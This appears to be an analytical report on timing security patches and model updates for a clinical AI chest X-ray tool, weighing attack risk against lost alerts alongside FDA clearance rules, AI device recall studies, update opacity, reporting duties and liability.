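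The hospital and the manufacturer can also change the inputs to this comparison. If twenty hospitals collect the test cases together, the wait falls to four days, and early release is better only when h is above about 1% a day. A firewall rule can also make waiting the better choice. At a daily chance of 0.2%, waiting loses 2.6 alerts, but a rule that cuts that chance to 0.02% reduces the loss to 0.26.

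When an ordinary security patch leaves every score on the stored images unchanged, q is close to zero, so the manufacturer should release the patch as soon as the basic tests are complete.

The calculation applies only to legal options. According to FDA guidance, if a change needs a new 510(k), the manufacturer may not distribute the changed device before clearance. This applies even if waiting is expected to do more harm than distributing it.

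### Harms the calculation leaves out

An attacker who takes over the tool's server may go on to the PACS. Suppose one attack in ten spreads this way and does as much harm as 1,000 lost alerts. The average harm per attack rises from 18 to 118, and the threshold for early release falls to 0.008% a day, or one attack in 33 years. If spread is likely enough, even switching off can be right. At a 0.05% daily chance of attack, switching off would be better than waiting if the average attack did as much harm as 7,200 lost alerts. A ransomware attack that closed a whole hospital might well do that much harm.

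The calculation also treats all lost alerts as equally harmful. Radiologists still read the images, so a lost alert usually means a delay. AuntMinnie's *FDA says AI doesn't exclude LVO cases from radiologist review* reports an FDA warning about software that flags blocked brain arteries. The agency was concerned that clinicians might not realise these tools only help them decide which scans to read first.

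A tool that wrongly finds nothing is probably more dangerous than one that everyone knows is off. In an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists missed 2.7% of cases without AI and 33% when the AI wrongly called an image normal. At those rates, radiologists would overlook about 0.5 of the 18 patients affected by an outage, but 2.3 of the 6.9 affected by a worse model. Counting overlooked patients raises the threshold for early release from 0.05% to about 0.7% a day. Switching off would lead to about seven overlooked collapsed lungs. The experiment was small and concerned possible lung cancer, so these figures are only a guide, but the difference is large enough to change the decision.

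Switching the model off for 71 days would also spare radiologists about 1,400 false alarms. A worse version of the model could produce more false alarms, though staff would probably notice a large increase on the first day.

The harm may also be concentrated in one group of patients. In the earlier example, a fifth of cases were patients X-rayed in bed, for whom sensitivity was 0.70. If the whole fall in overall sensitivity to 0.80 occurred in this group, their sensitivity would drop to 0.20. The total number of lost alerts would be the same as if the fall were spread across all patients, but few doctors would consider the two outcomes equivalent.

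### Estimating the chance of attack

The hardest input to estimate is h. There are no documented attacks on clinical models from which to calculate it, whereas attackers may try to exploit an ordinary software flaw soon after it is disclosed. The hospital therefore needs one estimate of h for attacks on the model and another for ordinary software flaws.

Evtimov and colleagues recommend comparing what an attacker would gain with the resources the attack would take. In their tests of deployed systems, attacks seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when the attacker knew every component, so failed attempts are a useful warning. If the X-ray tool's log shows a series of malformed images from one sender, staff should raise their estimate of h that day and repeat the calculation.

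A committee can decide without an exact figure by first calculating the threshold, then asking whether successful attacks are likely to occur more than once in five years. If the members can't agree, they should try more inputs and see whether the preferred option changes, because a single precise answer would give false confidence.

### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls provide some evidence of how often AI devices go wrong. In the United States, a recall doesn't always mean the hospital returns the product, because the manufacturer may correct it on site.

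*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled by November 2024, some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026) counted 43 recalled devices out of 903, with a median of 458 days between authorisation and recall.

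Neither figure gives q directly, because both studies followed devices rather than updates. Lee and colleagues attributed only two recalls to changes after sale, but their categories mostly describe what went wrong, so they could have counted an update that caused wrong diagnoses as a diagnostic error. They also left out software updates that manufacturers hadn't labelled as recalls.

Some recalls concern a single version. In May 2021, Caption Health recalled version 1.2.0 of its Caption AI ultrasound software, which was on 15 systems, because the software could include unintended video frames. The FDA record, reproduced in RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-2111-2021*, gives the exact version, so a hospital whose inventory listed software versions could have checked at once whether it was affected.

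A recall can also leave a hospital waiting for a fix. In Lee and colleagues' study, 108 recalls were still open at the end, 20 of them after more than three years. The fix may also need a new 510(k).

Hospitals can also suspend a model without a recall, as some did with a sepsis-alerting system during the pandemic.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) describes a device that may have become less safe after an update. The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Before the manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, the device had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. The agency has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. At least ten people were injured by November 2025, according to the reports.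 Two patients who had strokes are suing, and one argues that the device was safer before the update.

The increase is worrying, but it doesn't prove that the AI was at fault. The reports are unconfirmed, and we can't calculate a rate from them without knowing how many operations used the system before and after the change. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link.

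### Strict review of every version

The best argument for strict review is that a manufacturer has a financial interest in concluding that its update is safe, and a mistake in a locked model reaches every customer. A regulator can stop a bad version before it harms anyone. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. They suggest testing devices on patients before clearance, or issuing clearances that expire unless the manufacturer provides confirming data.

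However, the recalled devices had all been through FDA review. The reliability of a review also depends on the test behind it. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* reports that BriefCase, a tool that flags collapsed lungs, had a sensitivity of 94.2% on 139 positive X-rays (95% confidence interval 89.9% to 97.8%). A test of that size could easily miss a loss of two or three percentage points of sensitivity. The link between recalls and missing clinical evidence is also uncertain, since Ren and colleagues' estimate is compatible with no effect.

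If FDA review added 90 days to the 71-day test, the threshold for early release would fall from 0.05% to 0.02% a day. Manufacturers may avoid review by not updating at all. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020), in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, point out that applying costs money and implies that the current version is deficient, which is awkward if the FDA then refuses or delays the update. Feng and colleagues note that locking a model keeps out harmful updates but leaves it liable to decay.

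Strict review is therefore easier to justify for a retrained model than for a security patch. The recall data mainly support better clinical testing before first clearance, and provide little evidence on whether regulators should review every later version.

### Monitoring the whole system

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) argue that regulators should put less effort into advance plans for changes and more into continuous monitoring. They argue that the distinction between locked and adaptive models misses the main risks, which include drift and instability. A locked model can suffer from both, and adversarial examples exploit an extreme form of instability.

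Four months later, Gerke and colleagues argued that regulators should assess the whole system in which a model works, including its users and the insurers who pay for care. They discuss a hypothetical FDA example in which a retrained model warns of a patient's collapse 15 minutes earlier, with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate. Nurses may start to distrust the new alerts, though, because they come so long before any visible sign. A doctor's right to overrule a model also has little effect if the insurer pays only for what the model recommends. Computer-aided detection in mammography shows that the concern is realistic, since doctors who used it did no better than before and in some ways did worse.

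In its full form, the proposal could require a separate authorisation for each hospital, based on its staffing, training and insurance arrangements. Gerke and colleagues concede that regulators can't currently do this, partly because the FDA doesn't regulate the practice of medicine. They suggest starting with mandatory training, periodic inspections and studies of how staff react to a model's output. Manufacturers could also retrain the model on different subsets of the data to see how stable it is.

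Even these first steps need staff. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up with AI devices after losing key employees.

Monitoring's main weakness is that it detects harm only after patients have suffered it, and it may never detect an attack on a single patient. It is therefore a strong addition to testing before release but a poor substitute for it. Babic and colleagues are right that a regulator can't foresee every change, but an advance plan can at least specify the tests that a new version must pass.

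### Faster routes for manufacturers

The argument for faster approval, which appeals to manufacturers, starts with the history of the rules. According to *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, US and EU regulators first wrote them for hardware that was designed, tested and approved in order and then stayed largely the same. They later applied largely unchanged principles to software, and neither framework deals adequately with machine learning. If an attacker can develop an exploit in hours, a review that takes months leaves patients exposed to a weakness that the manufacturer may already know how to fix.

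This argument is convincing for retrained models, but it overstates how much of the delay comes from regulators. Ordinary security patches rarely need a submission, and all 71 days in the example are testing time. The FDA already offers a faster route through predetermined change control plans, which few manufacturers have used. Manufacturers could probably save more time by sharing test images between hospitals than by persuading the FDA to review faster.

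Generative AI may need different rules. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper. The agency is considering a "competency assessment" loosely based on how doctors train, followed by monitoring after sale. That monitoring might have to cover both the manufacturer's own model and the foundation model, which is the general-purpose model on which a product is built. This would be sensible, because another company may control the foundation model. The discussion paper is not draft guidance, so manufacturers can't rely on it yet.

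### Update opacity

Frequent updates can also make a model harder to use, even when each version performs well. In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) calls one cause "update opacity". It occurs when experts can't tell why the current version gives a different output from an earlier one for the same input.

Suppose version 3.2 of the X-ray tool raised an alert for a patient last month. Version 3.3 raises none for a new patient whose X-ray looks the same in every relevant respect. The radiologist can't tell whether the manufacturer has removed a false alarm or introduced a missed case. Over months of use, she has learned when to trust the tool, and some of that knowledge is now wrong. Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which updates sharply reduced the joint performance of people and models until the users adjusted. Tired users may also assume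 that the newest version is right.

Hatherley argues that when doctors change their minds, colleagues can ask them why, whereas even a small update can change a model's answers in ways that nobody can explain. A model also affects many more decisions than one doctor does. He is answering the objection that doctors change their minds too, and that medical guidelines change without every doctor knowing why. He accepts that unexplained changes cause trouble elsewhere, as when advice on protective equipment kept changing early in the pandemic.

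He considers three remedies and finds limits to each:

- Software could explain why two versions gave different answers, but its explanations would be approximations and might be falsely reassuring.
- An "update card" could list changes in performance and training data, but it wouldn't explain a particular result, and manufacturers couldn't keep it up if they updated every other day.
- Developers could aim for a high compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right.

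The two updates compared earlier both raised the number of detected collapsed lungs from 900 to 910 out of 1,000, but they differ in compatibility. The one that lost no earlier detections scores 100%, while the one that lost 40 scores 860 ÷ 900, or about 96%. A manufacturer could easily include this score in its notice to clinicians.

The best reply to Hatherley is that refusing updates doesn't keep a model's behaviour familiar. If a new scanner lowers the X-ray tool's sensitivity to 0.80, the radiologist's experience is out of date even though the version number is the same. A security patch that leaves every score unchanged causes no update opacity. Clinicians also have to adjust to a retrained model whether it arrives now or in 71 days, so update opacity matters little when deciding when to release a particular fix. It is a good reason to update models less often and to release security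 patches separately.

### Who decides and who must be told

The manufacturer decides whether to release a fix, and the hospital decides whether to install it or stop using the model. Feng and colleagues would let the hospital's monitoring team suspend a model whose performance has dropped substantially. The hospital's decision shouldn't belong to one department, because a radiologist sees the missed alerts, a security officer sees the attempted break-ins, and each may underestimate the risk the other sees.

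| Decision | Who decides | Who needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Release a fix early | Manufacturer, if no clearance is needed | Customers, including which tests are unfinished |
| Install it | Hospital's clinical and security leads together | Radiologists and monitoring staff |
| Suspend the model | The radiologist on duty with that authority | Everyone who uses the alerts, and the manufacturer |
| Keep using it with a known flaw | A senior manager who answers for both risks | The owner of the exception log |

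In the United States, 21 CFR part 803 covers reports of harm. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. It must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the manufacturer is. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Corrections made to reduce a risk to health fall under part 806.

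In the United Kingdom, NHS guidance tells staff to report concerns through their own risk-management process, to the developer, and to the MHRA's Yellow Card system.

A report about the X-ray tool should include the model version, the threshold and the fingerprint of the image. Without the version, investigators can't tell whether an update made the tool worse.

### Liability for patching and not patching

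A manufacturer can get into legal trouble for failing to patch. Failing to maintain the security processes that section 524B requires is a prohibited act, according to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation*. The law firm also describes the US Department of Justice's settlement with Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines. A whistleblower alleged that the company had ignored vulnerabilities and so misrepresented its products in government grants and contracts. The case relied on older quality rules, and Morgan Lewis expects section 524B to give prosecutors a clearer basis for such cases.

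A manufacturer can also face legal trouble for changing a product. The plaintiffs in the TruDi lawsuits blame an added feature, and a company that sells a changed device without a required clearance breaks the law even if nobody is hurt. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA hits RadLogics with warning letter*, the FDA called RadLogics' AlphaPoint software "adulterated" and "misbranded" because the company promoted it for detecting abnormalities in scans, which its clearance didn't cover. An update that added such a function without clearance could have the same result.

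Morgan Lewis notes that section 524B has no exception for legacy devices, and that the FDA's 2025 guidance doesn't explain how they could comply. The FDA could therefore refuse to clear a retrained model for one of these devices, and hospitals would have to keep using the existing model.

The hospital's legal position is less certain. It could face a claim if it ignored an available patch and a patient was harmed, or if it installed one that the manufacturer hadn't authorised. US courts sometimes judge negligence by comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent, which resembles the calculation above. A dated record of the inputs, the alternatives and the reasons would therefore help the hospital defend a decision that turned out badly. It could also count against a hospital that calculated a high risk and then did nothing.

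The NHS guidance warns that liability for harm from healthcare technologies has not been established in the UK. UK hospitals should therefore agree in writing with the manufacturer who pays if a patch installed before validation harms a patient, and who pays if an attack occurs while they wait for validation.
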